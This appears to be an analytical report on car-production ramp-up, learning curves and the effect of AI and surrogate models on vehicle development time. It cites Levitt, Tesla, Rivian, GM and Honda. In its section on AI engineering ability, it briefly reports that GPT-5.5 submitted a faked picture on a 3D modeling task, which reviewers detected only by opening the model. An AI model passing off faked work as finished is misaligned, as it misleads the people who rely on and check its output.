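The analysis leaves out the first few weeks, when the plant built only a few dozen prototypes a week, and begins with the first week in which it made more than 100 cars. That week, the average car had about 70 defects. Eight weeks later it had about 20, a fall of roughly 70 percent, though the paper's introduction gives more than 80 percent. By the end of the model year, the average was around 10.

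Separate quality audits make it unlikely that reported problems fell because workers became less willing to report them as the year went on. Inspectors thoroughly checked 15 to 20 finished cars a day and gave more points to more serious faults. The average score also fell by about 70 percent in the first eight to ten weeks, and the most serious faults declined fastest.

The defect rate closely followed a power law:

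*defects per car = A × E^(−0.3)*

*E* is the number of cars the plant has already built and *A* is a constant. Each doubling of *E* reduces defects by about 19 percent, and each tenfold increase halves them. Cumulative production rose a hundredfold in the first eight weeks, so the formula predicts a 75 percent fall in defects, which is between the two figures in the paper. Improvement then slows because each tenfold increase takes longer. At 4,000 cars a week, a plant needs about two weeks to go from 1,000 cars to 10,000, but more than five months to go from 10,000 to 100,000. A plant can therefore reach its full production rate while it still has many defects to remove.

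In Levitt and colleagues' statistical model, defects fell as the plant built more cars, but the passage of time alone did not reduce them any further. When the researchers allowed for forgetting, they estimated that the plant lost 3 to 7 percent of its accumulated experience each week, though this barely improved the model's fit. At 5 percent a week, a four-week stop would raise defects by only about 6 percent.

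Seven weeks after the first shift started, the plant added a second shift of new workers, who had spent one week watching the first shift at the stations where they would work. The second shift took three weeks to match the first shift's output, but it had fewer defects almost from the beginning, and over the year its defect rate was about 5 to 10 percent lower. This suggests that the skill did not lie mainly with experienced workers, because the new shift would then have started with many more defects.

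Levitt and colleagues conclude that most of the learning was stored in the plant's organization and equipment rather than in individual workers. This could include corrected tool settings, clearer instructions and parts that suppliers had fixed, all of which a new worker can use on the first day. Large differences in the number of missing workers had only a small effect on defects, which supports this conclusion.

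The researchers can't completely rule out that the new workers learned a lot during their week of watching. But even perfect copying would not have given them a lower defect rate than the first shift's. Adding a second shift may still raise defects on the first. During the second shift's three-week buildup, first-shift defects were about 15 percent higher than expected, perhaps because people who had been solving the first shift's problems were now helping the second. The increase was statistically clear in the daily data but not in the weekly data.

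**New versions of the car.** The plant started with one sedan. In December it added a second sedan built on the same platform, and in March a specialized version of the first. Each new version began with far more defects than the cars already in production, even though experienced workers built it. The second sedan caught up with the first after four weeks. The specialized version never did, averaging 16 defects in the last 12 weeks of the model year, compared with eight for each sedan. Its launch was also associated with almost 30 percent more defects on the original sedan.

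Knowledge therefore passed easily to new workers doing the same jobs, but existing workers could apply little of it to new jobs. A fifth of the stations caused more than 80 percent of defects, so engineers who correct those stations first can remove most of the faults without retraining the whole workforce.

The results come from one plant, and they do not show that building cars alone improves a plant. Levitt and colleagues argue that production gives managers a chance to find and correct faults, which agrees with Terwiesch and Bohn's view that a plant has to devote effort to learning. If managers only ran the line and repaired each car afterward, the same faults could return the next day.

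### Tesla's Model 3 and Rivian's R2

Tesla began building the Model 3, an electric sedan, in July 2017. It planned to make 5,000 a week by the end of that year. Tesla's quarterly production reports show how far it fell behind:

| Quarter | Model 3s built | Average per week | Share of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2017 | 260 | 20 | 0.4% |
| Fourth, 2017 | 2,425 | 187 | 4% |
| First, 2018 | 9,766 | 751 | 15% |
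| Second, 2018 | 28,578 | 2,198 | 44% |
| Third, 2018 | 53,239 | 4,095 | 82% |
| Fourth, 2018 | 61,394 | 4,723 | 94% |

Tesla's output followed an S-shaped curve. It grew most between the second and third quarters of 2018, about a year after the start of production, whereas the simple formula has output growing most at the start. Over these 18 months Tesla built about 234,000 fewer cars than it would have at 5,000 a week, or about 47 weeks of production at that rate.

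Tesla built just over 5,000 Model 3s in the last week of June 2018, six months behind schedule. But it averaged only about 4,100 a week over the next quarter, so a record week is weak evidence that a plant has reached its full rate.

Much of the delay came from machines that did not work as planned. At Tesla's battery factory in Nevada, engineers had to rewrite the software for part of the battery module line. At the car plant in Fremont, California, Tesla removed a complicated network of conveyors meant to bring parts to the line. It later added a less automated assembly line in a large tent. Chief executive Elon Musk said in April 2018 that excessive automation had been his mistake. These repairs were closer to reinstalling the line than to ordinary practice on it, which helps explain why the launch curve stayed flat for so long at the start.

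For the R2, Rivian took a different approach. Scaringe said on the call that the company built several rounds of test vehicles on a pilot line and then, from the beginning of 2026, built more in the plant itself. Rivian had trouble with its first vehicles, when it launched a pickup, an SUV and a delivery van within three months and offered thousands of combinations. Scaringe wanted to avoid repeating this, so the R2 started with one expensive version and few colors. The study by Levitt and colleagues supports starting with one version, because new versions set back the plant they studied.

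Particle.news' *Rivian Pushes R2 Into Volume Production* dates the first saleable R2s to April 22, 2026, and mentions internal counts of more than 500 built before outside customers received any. Those deliveries began on June 9, according to Popa (2026), in *Rivian begins R2 deliveries*. Rivian does not publish R2 output separately, but its totals for all models narrow down the possibilities. Weintraub (2026), in *Rivian continues to ramp with R2 even as EV market growth slows*, gives the quarterly figures:

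| Quarter of 2026 | Vehicles built | Vehicles delivered |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10,236 | 10,365 |
| Second | 12,613 | 12,194 |
| Third | 19,751 | 19,248 |

Kalmowitz (2026) reports in *Rivian Is Doing The Damn Thing* that in the third quarter the R2 outsold Rivian's older pickup and SUV combined, and also outsold its delivery van. The R2 must have made up more than a third of deliveries, or at least 6,400. If Rivian built as many of its other vehicles as in the first quarter, before R2 production began, it built about 9,500 R2s. The number could be higher if output of the older models fell. BNP Paribas analysts had forecast about 7,000 deliveries for the quarter, according to The Truth About Cars' *Rivian Begins Production of Second EV with R2 Deliveries Coming in Q2* (2026).

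AJC (2025), the Atlanta newspaper, puts the plant's capacity for the R2 at up to 155,000 a year, which is about 3,000 a week.

| | Model 3 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of production | July 2017 | April 22, 2026 |
| Planned full rate per week | 5,000 | About 3,000 |
| Built in the first full quarter after the quarter of SOP | 2,425 | Roughly 6,400 to 9,500 |
| Share of full rate in that quarter | 4% | 17% to 25% |

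At about the same age, the R2 program was making 2.6 to 3.9 times as many vehicles as the Model 3 program had. The gap is larger when output is measured as a share of the planned rate, because Tesla's planned rate was higher. The comparison slightly favors Rivian because it had built vehicles at its Normal plant for years, while Tesla was also starting up a new battery factory. Rivian was running mainly one shift, so if its stated capacity requires two, the plant was building a third to a half of what one shift could eventually build.

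The R2's slow start went better than Tesla's, but Rivian still put the extra cost of the ramp-up at about $100 million in the second quarter alone. This included fast freight, temporary premiums paid to suppliers and factory costs that Rivian could not yet spread over many vehicles.

### Slow production or slow sales

Low output during a launch can mean that the plant can't build more cars or that the company can't sell more. These problems need different remedies, and output figures alone don't distinguish them. Unsold stock is a better guide because it grows when demand is the limit, until the company offers discounts or slows the plant. When the plant is the limit, almost every car should go to a buyer soon after it leaves the line.

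Production clearly limited Model 3 sales during the first year. At the end of June 2018, Tesla still reported about 420,000 reservations, ten times the number of Model 3s it had built. The deposits were refundable, so not all reservation holders would have bought a car, but Tesla could have lost most of them and still sold every Model 3 it made.

The R2 arrived in a weaker market for electric vehicles. Weintraub reports that they made up 6 to 7 percent of US light-vehicle sales in 2026, down from a peak of more than 10 percent in 2025, before federal purchase credits ended. Over the first three quarters, Rivian built only about 800 more vehicles than it delivered, so it can't have accumulated many unsold R2s unless it was also selling off older stock. On the second-quarter call, an analyst asked whether supply or demand would limit deliveries over the next year. Scaringe described suppliers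 as the main concern and said more people had turned reservations into orders than Rivian expected.

He had a reason to describe demand as strong, but other reports also suggest that production was limited. Hansen (2026) mentions computer chip shortages in *R2 becomes Rivian’s top seller as construction progresses at $5B Georgia plant*. In October, Rivian also raised the low end of its 2026 delivery forecast by 2,000 vehicles, after a quarter in which the only R2 it sold was the most expensive version.

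Demand could limit output as the plant speeds up. Rivian planned to add the second shift by the end of September, but cheaper versions of the R2 were not due until late 2026 or 2027. If Rivian runs out of buyers for the $58,000 version before the cheaper ones arrive, output may level off even though the plant could build more. To meet its forecast of 67,000 to 70,000 deliveries, Rivian has to deliver 25,200 to 28,200 vehicles in the fourth quarter. If sales of its other models stay at their first-quarter level, 14,800 to 17,800 of those must be R2s, which is less than half of the plant's stated capacity.

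## What design software and AI have saved so far

Rivian's slow start with the R2 came after its engineers had finished most of the design work. The savings that carmakers report from design software and AI are mostly in earlier work, such as choosing shapes, simulating crashes and reviewing tests. Carmakers may claim to have shortened a task, a design cycle or a whole program. A huge time saving on one task can shorten the design cycle only slightly and the program not at all.

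Suppose the hatchback's engineers are testing its door sills in a simulated side crash. Each design cycle takes four working days: two to prepare the model, and two to study the result and agree on the next change. The simulation takes 15 hours, running from 5 p.m. to 8 a.m. Cutting it to one minute would make it 900 times faster but save no working days if the engineers still ran one simulation per cycle.

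Engineers gain more if they use the software's speed to compare 50 sill designs in each cycle. If they then need four cycles instead of ten, they finish in 16 working days instead of 40. But if stylists need 30 days to settle the outer panels, design freeze moves only from day 40 to day 30. The program gains ten of the 24 days the engineers saved, and the other 14 become slack.

### Better software and longer programs in the 1990s

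Western carmakers had better design software than their Japanese rivals in the late 1990s, but they had not become faster at developing cars. Stefan Thomke's analysis in MIT Sloan Management Review of the Harvard lead-time surveys covers 72 projects from 1980 to 1999, with data on design software from the third round. By the late 1990s, American and European companies used three-dimensional computer models much more than Japanese companies, some of which still relied partly on two-dimensional drawings. Western crash simulations were also more detailed.

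Yet Japan's lead in engineering hours and development time widened again during the decade. The number of physical prototypes per project did not fall significantly, and on average Western companies built at least as many as Japanese ones. Thomke found that neither the share of new parts nor the number of body types explained the number of prototypes.

He argues that companies bought new tools without changing how people worked. Some Japanese companies ran their first crash simulations within months of starting a vehicle's layout. Their simulation models were probably far from perfect, but they led engineers in different departments to solve problems together early. Other companies started simulating months later, when more of the design depended on the parts they were testing.

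Western companies also employed more specialists to run the software. An engineer who wanted to try a thicker bracket had to explain the idea to a specialist and wait for the result. If each hand-off takes two days, asking a question and getting the answer adds four days, however fast the computer is. Japanese engineers did more of this work themselves, and Toyota preferred simpler tools that its engineers could use directly.

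Some engineers also distrusted the simulations. When managers paid for more of them, some teams built extra prototypes to check the results, so the company spent more on both. Thomke accepts that the engineers were sometimes right, because some virtual tests were poor substitutes for real ones. For crash tests, he blames managers for failing to persuade engineers to change their habits.

He also allows for other explanations. Western companies had less reason to hurry because they were earning record profits while some Japanese companies struggled. Some also suffered from bureaucracy and poor planning. The savings in prototypes may have come in projects that started too late for the study, or stricter safety rules may have hidden them. If new rules added 20 prototypes to a program and simulation removed 20, the total would stay the same even though the software had worked.

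The comparison of design software covers only 18 projects, too few to separate these causes. It is good evidence that advanced software does not guarantee a short program, but it can't show how long the Western programs would have taken without that software.

### How a surrogate model learns a crash

Many of the newer AI tools reduce the computing time of simulations. An ordinary crash simulation divides the car's structure into small elements and repeatedly calculates the forces between them as the structure folds. A surrogate model, trained on the results of such simulations, predicts new results much faster.

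*Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention* (Curtosi, Ruiz Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) describes surrogate models that the Spanish carmaker SEAT and the engineering company IDIADA built for a side crash in which the car hits a 254 mm wide pole at 33 km/h. The engineers chose eight quantities to vary, including the thickness of the sill and the point where the pole strikes. They spread 200 designs across the allowed ranges and ran a conventional simulation of each.

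The engineers trained the surrogate on 150 of these simulations, using a program that repeatedly adjusted the numbers inside the model to bring its predictions closer to the simulated results. They used another 25 to decide when to stop training and kept the last 25 for a final test.

To predict a new crash, the surrogate starts with about 280,000 points on the undamaged structure. It predicts the acceleration *a* of each point, then updates the point's velocity *v* and position *x* over a time step Δ*t* of 5 milliseconds:

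*new v = v + a × Δt*

*new x = x + new v × Δt*

If a point is moving at 9 m/s and the surrogate predicts that it slows by 400 m/s², its velocity after a 5-millisecond step is 9 − 400 × 0.005, or 7 m/s, and it moves 35 mm during the step. The surrogate starts each new step from its previous prediction until it has covered 70 milliseconds, so an early error affects all the later steps. In the final test, the best model's typical error was 3.2 mm averaged over the crash and about 6 mm at the end.

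A model with a small average error can still be dangerously wrong about some designs, so Curtosi and colleagues also checked how well their models predicted the space left for the occupant, measured from the post between the doors to the tunnel along the middle of the floor. The best model's predictions were on average 4.2 mm too small, which is on the safe side, but the standard deviation was 10.1 mm. If the errors are normally distributed, the model would overestimate the space in about a third of designs, and by more than 10 mm in 8 percent. One version of the model that did not account for parts touching as the structure folded overestimated the space by 46 mm on average.

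The speed figures need similar care:

| Method | Time per design | Compared with the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate on one graphics processor | 2.6 seconds | |
| Ordinary simulation of the reduced test model | About 15 minutes | About 350 times as long |
| Typical simulation of a full industrial vehicle model | 10 to 15 hours | About 14,000 to 21,000 times as long |

The surrogate was trained on the reduced model and predicted only that model's crashes, so the factor of 350 is the only like-for-like comparison. The larger factors compare its run time with that of a more detailed simulation whose results it has never reproduced. A surrogate for a full industrial model would probably take longer per design and need more memory. The most accurate version of the existing surrogate already used 76 gigabytes on each graphics processor during training, and such processors commonly have 80.

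The 2.6 seconds also exclude the simulations needed for training. If a team wants to examine *N* designs, runs *S* simulations to train and test the surrogate, and checks its *C* best designs with ordinary simulation, then

*simulations saved = N − (S + C)*

If a surrogate model requires 200 simulations for training and testing and ten for checking, a team that examines 1,000 designs saves 790 simulations. A team that needs to examine only 50 designs would have to run 160 more simulations than without the surrogate. At 10 to 15 hours each, the 200 initial simulations of a full vehicle model would take 2,000 to 3,000 hours, although a company with enough computers can run many at once.

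Another type of crash may also need a new surrogate. Curtosi and colleagues tested only one type, using new designs within the ranges of the training data, and did not model tearing metal. An engineer who moves the battery or changes the sill from steel to aluminum can't assume that the errors will be the same.

*Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* (Nabian, Chavare and colleagues, 2025) reports similar limits from a joint project between General Motors and the chipmaker NVIDIA. The project used 150 simulations of a body structure with more than 200 parts. Its surrogate models predicted movement well but were less accurate for velocity and especially acceleration. Because acceleration strongly affects injuries, a model that can rank floor designs by how far they buckle may still be unable to show which one protects people better. Training the main versions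 took 8,000 passes through the data at about 110 seconds each, or about ten days on eight graphics processors.

### The same method in a virtual wind tunnel

Surrogates for aerodynamics predict air pressure and friction on the car's surface. These forces add up to the drag, which affects fuel use and electric range. *A Benchmarking Framework for AI models in Automotive Aerodynamics* (Tangsali, Ranade and colleagues, 2025) reports that an accurate airflow simulation can take hours or days. Dividing the surface and the surrounding air into small cells can take up much of that time, so a surrogate that still needs this step leaves much of the delay. Some models skip this step by working from points scattered over the surface.

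Average accuracy is a poor guide here too, because stylists often want to know whether a small change raises or lowers drag. If a car has a drag coefficient of 0.250 with one mirror design and 0.248 with another, a surrogate with a typical error of 0.003 may rank the designs wrongly, though it will rank them correctly if it overestimates both by the same amount. Tangsali and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a model predicts such changes and checking its worst errors.

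A surrogate's worst errors matter most when a computer uses it to search for the best design. If 1,000 car shapes have the same true drag and the surrogate's predictions for them differ only by chance, the search will pick the shape whose drag the surrogate underestimates most. Engineers usually recheck the best designs with ordinary simulation, which catches such mistakes but uses up some of the time the surrogate saved.

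Tangsali and colleagues made the test harder by choosing a tenth of their test shapes from those with the most drag and a tenth from those with the least. But all 500 shapes in the dataset are variants of one sedan, so good results on it are weak evidence of how well the surrogate would work on a pickup.

### From 25 hours to six minutes at Honda

Honda has taken one AI surrogate beyond the research stage. The surrogate predicts the direction of the short glass fibers in molded plastic parts such as brackets. The plastic is stronger along the fibers than across them, so crash engineers need to know their direction. They normally get this from a simulation of molten plastic flowing into the mold, which takes a specialist about 25 hours per part. Ito, Nakagawa and Tatsukawa (2026) report in *From AI Surrogate to Engineering Tool* that crash engineers can prepare the same information themselves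 in about six minutes with the new tool.

Most of those 25 hours were not computing time:

| Step in the old method | Hours |
|---|---|
| Dividing the part into small elements | 20 |
| Entering the molding conditions | 2 |
| Simulating the flow | 2.5 |
| Extracting the fiber directions | 0.5 |

Honda's tool saves so much time because it replaces the flow simulation, prepares the part's shape automatically, and writes the result into the crash model. A surrogate that replaced only the simulation would have left 22.5 hours of work. If engineers don't know where the plastic will enter the mold, they need about ten more minutes to estimate it.

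Engineers often skipped the step because they had no time to repeat it after each design change. Instead, they treated the plastic as equally strong in all directions. In those cases the tool improves accuracy but does not save the 25 hours. In a pedestrian-impact test on one bracket, the simulation that assumed equal strength underestimated the peak force by 19 percent, while the one that used the predicted fiber directions overestimated it by 11.4 percent.

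Honda got that result only after correcting a gap in the training data. The bracket is ring-shaped, but only two of the 20 training shapes were, so the first prediction had a peak-force error of 21 percent, just over Honda's limit of 20 percent. The engineers then trained a separate model for ring-shaped parts.

The project began in 2021, and Honda's pedestrian-safety experts approved the tool for design work in March 2025. By then the team had run about 36,500 flow simulations, including those for earlier trials, and spent about 1,450 hours training models. The tool handles one grade of plastic and molds with one or two entry points. Honda now uses it for a few purposes, such as investigating fractures after tests, but not yet routinely in full-vehicle simulations. Ito and colleagues say the number of uses so far is small and report no effect on the length of a vehicle program.

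### Thirty-five bumpers and a language model

*Surrogate-Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model—Orchestrated Workflow* (Ito, Katagiri and colleagues, 2026) describes how another Honda team used surrogates to search for front-end designs that would protect a pedestrian's leg. The team started with a production car's front bumper and, to create a difficult case, set stricter limits than it had been designed for. The bumper failed three of the 13 injury measures. The search tried 500 alternatives in seconds and found 35 that met every limit. The team estimates that ordinary simulation would have taken weeks.

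Training the surrogate models took 1,800 simulations, whereas Honda could have tested the 500 designs in the search directly with 500. The surrogates reduce the total number of simulations only if Honda reuses them for at least four searches of that size. They can still shorten a program on the first search if engineers run the training simulations before stylists need an answer.

The surrogates predict that all 35 bumpers meet the limits, but some may fail a full simulation. If each of a bumper's 13 injury values has a 95 percent chance of actually being within its limit, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 13 are is 0.95^13, or 51 percent. The training simulations modeled the test leg in detail but represented the front of the car with simple springs and masses. Ito and colleagues consider this good enough for comparing early styling ideas, but engineers must still run detailed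 simulations of the designs they choose.

An engineer typed in how far the hood, grille and bumper could move, and a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, turned this into limits for the search program. GPT-4o then started the search and answered questions about the results, such as which bumper had changed least. The search was fast because the surrogates predicted the injuries. The language model made the tools easier to use without a specialist, which could reduce the hand-offs that Thomke found in Western companies.

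Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Automotive Engineering-Centric Agentic AI Workflow Framework*, propose a larger role for AI. Their framework, from the software company Siemens, uses agents, which are AI systems that can choose and carry out a series of steps with other software. Suppose a program can't find mounting points for a suspension that handles well and fits in the available space. Today an engineer has to read the logs, work out which requirements conflict and start again. An agent would compare the failure with earlier projects and rank the possible next steps by a score, with the lowest score being best:

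*score = α × performance gap + β × broken limits + γ × cost*

The weights α, β and γ set how much each problem matters. Suppose that giving the suspension 5 mm more space scores 2 for the remaining gap, 0 for broken limits and 3 for cost, while restarting from a different layout scores 2, 4 and 1. With all weights at 1, the totals are 5 and 7, so the agent recommends more space, which has the lower total. If γ, the weight on cost, is 3, the totals are 11 and 9, and the agent recommends a restart. The engineer still makes the decision, and may know that the exhaust pipe needs the 5 mm.

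Tong and colleagues call this an industrial vision and leave tests in real companies for later. Their examples show how an agent could remove waiting and repeated diagnosis from a design cycle, but not how many days it would save.

### What carmakers report

Most of the figures carmakers publish are for individual tasks. Hyundai says AI has cut the time its engineers spend finding and reviewing crash-test material by 90 percent, according to PYMNTS's *Hyundai Cuts Crash Test Review Time by 90% With AI* (2026). An engineer who spent one day a week on this would save 0.9 days, or 18 percent of a five-day week. Hyundai started organizing the underlying data in 2019, so a company with scattered records could not expect the same result from buying the software alone.

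In an interview published by S&P Global, a specialist in test data said the most visible bottlenecks in Western programs are validation and finding the causes of faults, and that engineers there spend too much time checking whether they can trust their data. Faster review of test data would shorten a program when a repair or design decision depends on the results, but not when the next prototype is still months away.

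General Motors (GM) has published the widest range of claims. In *General Motors Is Cutting Its Development Cycles in Half*, Jason Fischer, who heads GM's virtual integration engineering, says a front-crash simulation that used to take 15 hours now takes less than a minute. Ars Technica's *From 15 hours to one minute* (2026) reports the same change. Fischer writes in an article published by GM (2026) that roof-crush simulations, which used to take 8 to 40 hours, now take less than five minutes.

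GM says its designers can turn a sketch into images and a short animation in less than a day, a process that used to take months. Ballentine, in *GM is using AI to design vehicles. Here's what that means*, says it now takes days. Either would save a lot of time on the animation, but managers still have to decide whether to build the car.

The company's virtual wind tunnel is more likely to have shortened a design cycle. Designers and aerodynamics engineers used to wait days or weeks to learn how a change in shape affected drag, and now they can see the effect while they are working on the change. This lets them make the next decision sooner, which shortening an overnight simulation may not do.

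| Claim | Level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai: finding and reviewing crash-test material | Task | Not given | 90% less time |
| GM: front-crash simulation | Task | 15 hours | Less than 1 minute |
| GM: roof-crush simulation | Task | 8 to 40 hours | Less than 5 minutes |
| GM: feedback on drag | Design cycle | Days or weeks | Immediate |
| GM: commissioning of plant equipment | Stage of a program | Not given | Weeks shorter |
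| GM: Hummer electric truck | Program | Four to five years | Two years |
| GM: future vehicles | Program | Four to six years | Two years, as a target |

The commissioning figure comes from GM, which credits several virtual methods, including simulating equipment before installing it. Commissioning can take up weeks of the critical path, so this claim is more relevant to launch dates than the one about faster animation. But GM doesn't give the number of weeks or list the plants.

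Some carmakers also use the extra computing speed to consider more designs, which does not necessarily bring the launch forward. GM simulated 300,000 battery designs before it built any cells (Lichtenberg, 2026, *GM simulated 300,000 EV battery designs*). The simulations took 34,000 years of computer time spread over many processors, an average of 41 days per design. Nobody would have built 300,000 real cells, so the number of designs measures how widely GM searched and can't be counted as time saved. GM still has to make and test the cells it chooses.

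### Whether AI shortened the programs

The Hummer, the only completed program in the table, took two years to go from initial designs to the showroom, compared with four or five for a typical vehicle. GM credits virtual development for the difference. Older simulation software may have helped, but the newest AI tools can't have, because the first trucks reached customers in December 2021. The paper on the crash surrogates that GM and NVIDIA tested came out four years later and described the work as exploratory.

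Extra effort was another cause. Sterling Anderson, GM's chief product officer, told an interviewer that the team had done "a number of Herculean things," according to the Miami Herald. A company can assign its best engineers to one important truck and give it priority at every test site, but it can't do this for all its vehicles at once. Anderson wants two-year programs to become normal but acknowledges that GM isn't there yet.

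Recent statements still describe faster development as a goal. Feder (2026), in *GM Is Building New V8s, EVs, and Self-Driving Cars at Once*, reported in October that Jaclyn McQuaid, who runs GM's vehicle products, had explained how AI could halve development time. Gosselin (2026), in *GM mise sur la simulation assistée par IA pour suivre la cadence* ("GM bets on AI-assisted simulation to keep pace"), cites the 2027 Chevrolet Silverado as an example of gains from simulation, though some of the benefits are still to be confirmed.

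GM is also changing how its engineers work. Fischer writes that the shift to departments working at the same time from shared data is "bigger than any one AI tool." *I want to see red* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Anderson and the battery chief Kurt Kelty, both formerly at Tesla, encourage engineers to take risks and report problems openly. If GM's next vehicles arrive sooner, these changes will be part of the reason. AI may help the changes succeed, because departments can share a model more easily when it produces results in minutes, so it is difficult to separate the time saved by AI from the time saved by the new ways of working.

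On present evidence, the companies that have shortened their programs most did so more by reusing parts and making decisions faster than by using AI. McKinsey recommends lean governance and technology-driven project management to companies that want to catch up with China's electric-car makers. Renault used complete virtual models for the Twingo, but it also reused a platform and made decisions faster. It has not published how many months each of these saved.

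The early choice of what to build may also limit the effect of design tools. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The best thing that you can do for your career is to* that AI is cutting weeks of work to days at Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, but can't determine what car the company should make. The company's technology chief plans to hire hundreds more people even as the tools spread.

The newest tools are also too recent to have shortened many complete programs. A car that reached buyers in late 2026 after a four-year program was still a concept in 2022, so a tool engineers adopted in 2025 could affect only the later stages. If GM started a program with its current tools in mid-2026 and met its two-year target, the vehicle would reach buyers in mid-2028.

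## Whether advanced AI could shorten the cycle

Nobody has yet developed a car with AI much more capable than today's, so how far such AI could shorten the cycle is a question for argument and rough calculation. The case for a large reduction has four premises:

1. Much of the cycle consists of engineering and coordination.
2. Advanced AI could do that work far faster than people do.
3. The work lies on the critical path.
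4. The physical stages would not become longer and absorb the gain.

### How much of the cycle is desk work

Clark and colleagues divide development into two kinds of basic task, engineering and coordination, by treating a product as information embodied in materials. Their model has no separate task for the weeks a foundry spends casting a die, so it doesn't establish that the whole cycle is desk work or show how much of the calendar engineers take up.

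The table below groups the stages by what mainly determines how long they take. A stage counts as mixed if another kind of work also takes a substantial part of the time.

| Stage | What mainly sets its length | Mixed with |
|---|---|---|
| Market research and concept | Information work | Human decision |
| Program approval | Human decision | |
| Styling | Human decision | Information work |
| Product engineering and simulation | Information work | |
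| Process planning and robot programming | Information work | |
| Engineering prototypes | Physical making | Information work |
| Design freeze | Human decision | |
| Die and mold design | Information work | |
| Building the tools | Physical making | |
| Tool tryout and buyoff | Physical making | Information work, human decision |
| Supplier approval and run-at-rate | Testing that takes elapsed time | Information work, human decision |
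| Crash tests | Physical making of test cars | Information work |
| Durability, corrosion and climate tests | Testing that takes elapsed time | |
| Software testing | Information work | Testing that takes elapsed time |
| Type approval | Testing that takes elapsed time | Human decision |
| Pilot builds | Physical making | Learning on the line |
| Removal and installation | Physical installation | |
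| Commissioning | Physical installation | Information work |
| Operator training | Learning on the line | |
| Ramp-up | Learning on the line | Physical making |

Some stages combine physical work with analysis, and AI could speed up the analysis. During tryout, for example, AI could help toolmakers work out what to correct, but they would still need the press and the milling machine for each correction. In commissioning, AI could fix a control program in minutes, but a technician would still have to find a cable plugged into the wrong socket.

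Human decisions are harder to classify, because much of the time they take is waiting. If a program needs ten decisions in a row and managers meet once a week, each decision waits half a week on average, for a total of five weeks. Daily meetings would cut the total to about five days. Renault gained time on the Twingo this way without AI. A company could also let AI settle routine questions, such as which of two approved clips to use. It is less likely to let AI choose a body style or approve a budget, because people will have to answer for the result.

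Desk work makes up much of the first half of a program but only scattered tasks in the second, so the cycle as a whole is not largely desk work.

### Whether AI could do the engineering

The Remote Labor Index comes fairly close to testing the skills involved. It has 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, including computer-aided design, 3D modeling and architecture, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* ("AI at work, ranked", 2026). The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best score rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2. Anthropic also says its new models designed three working electronic devices from scratch in pre-release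 testing.

By a crude calculation, if AI instantly did 41.3 percent of the work in a 16-month engineering stage and people did the rest at their usual pace, the stage would take 9.4 months, making it 1.7 times as fast. For the stage to go ten times as fast, AI would have to remove 90 percent of the time.

Car engineering could be harder or easier for AI than freelance projects. It could be harder because an engineer designing a tailgate has to agree on each change with the people responsible for the seal, the wiring and the stamping dies, while a freelance project comes with a written brief and ends with a delivery. It could be easier because engineers can correct a result that is nearly right, which the index counts as a failure.

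Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). But the best result on the index rose about sixteenfold in 13 months, so today's scores are weak evidence of what AI could do during a vehicle program that starts now and ends in 2030.

Checking AI's work takes up some of the time it saves. If an engineer needs ten hours to design a bracket, and AI designs it in one hour but the engineer then spends two hours checking it, the job goes 3.3 times as fast instead of ten. 新智元 reports that, in a trial for the index, AI reviewers gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the score that human reviewers did. On a 3D modeling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a faked picture, which reviewers could detect only by opening the 3D model. Engineers can automate more of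 the checking where a trusted simulation exists, but for new materials or unusual shapes they may have to wait for a physical test.

**Coordination.** AI might save more time by reducing the number of people who have to coordinate. In the projects for which Clark and colleagues had staffing figures, those with more engineers took longer, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation was 0.61 after they allowed for the car's size, price, body types and scope. Part of the reason may be that the number of possible working pairs grows much faster than the team:

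*pairs = n(n − 1) / 2*

The average Japanese project involved 485 engineers and support staff, or about 117,000 pairs of people. The average American project involved 903, or about 407,000 pairs. A team of 100 people with capable AI would have 4,950. Most pairs never need to talk, and some projects may have added staff because they were late, so the correlation between team size and lateness can't be used to estimate how many months a smaller team would save. It does suggest that AI that replaced hand-offs between specialists would help more than AI that only made each specialist faster.

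A common objection is that much of what engineers know was never written down. Tong and colleagues agree that engineers often explain their reasons aloud in reviews but leave them off the slides, and that later teams spend time rediscovering the same solutions. They propose recording the reviews and storing the speech with the matching slides, so that AI can retrieve the reasons a team rejected an earlier design. The recordings would not capture knowledge that nobody explained, such as a toolmaker's feel for how far to grind a die, unless sensors or measurements recorded the result.

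### A 42-month critical path

The months in the following calculation are assumed, not measured. They describe a program whose critical path contains 16 months of engineering, 12 of tooling, ten of builds and validation, and four of installation and launch. If engineering goes *s* times as fast and nothing else changes, then

*length in months = 16/s + 26*

| Stage | Now | Engineering ten times faster | Instant engineering | Ten times faster, with a third less tooling and validation |
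|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 16 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Tooling | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Builds and validation | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Installation and launch | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 42 | 27.6 | 26 | 20.3 |

Doubling the speed of engineering would shorten the program to 34 months, achieving half of the time savings possible from faster engineering. Engineering ten times as fast would save another 6.4 months, and instant engineering only 1.6 more. Beyond a tenfold speedup, reducing corrections to tools and test cars would therefore save more time than designing faster.

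The answer depends heavily on the split. Here are three programs of the same length:

| Engineering, tooling, validation, installation (months) | Engineering ten times faster | With a third less tooling and validation as well |
|---|---|---|
| 24, 8, 6, 4 | 20.4 | 15.7 |
| 16, 12, 10, 4 | 27.6 | 20.3 |
| 8, 14, 14, 6 | 34.8 | 25.5 |

An all-new electric car with new software may resemble the top row, and a car that reuses a platform the bottom row. McKinsey's stage chart gives a more extreme case, in which styling and design validation take 28 of a mass-market company's 45 months. If all of that went ten times faster, the program would take 19.8 months. But those 28 months also include physical models and management decisions, so the real saving would be smaller.

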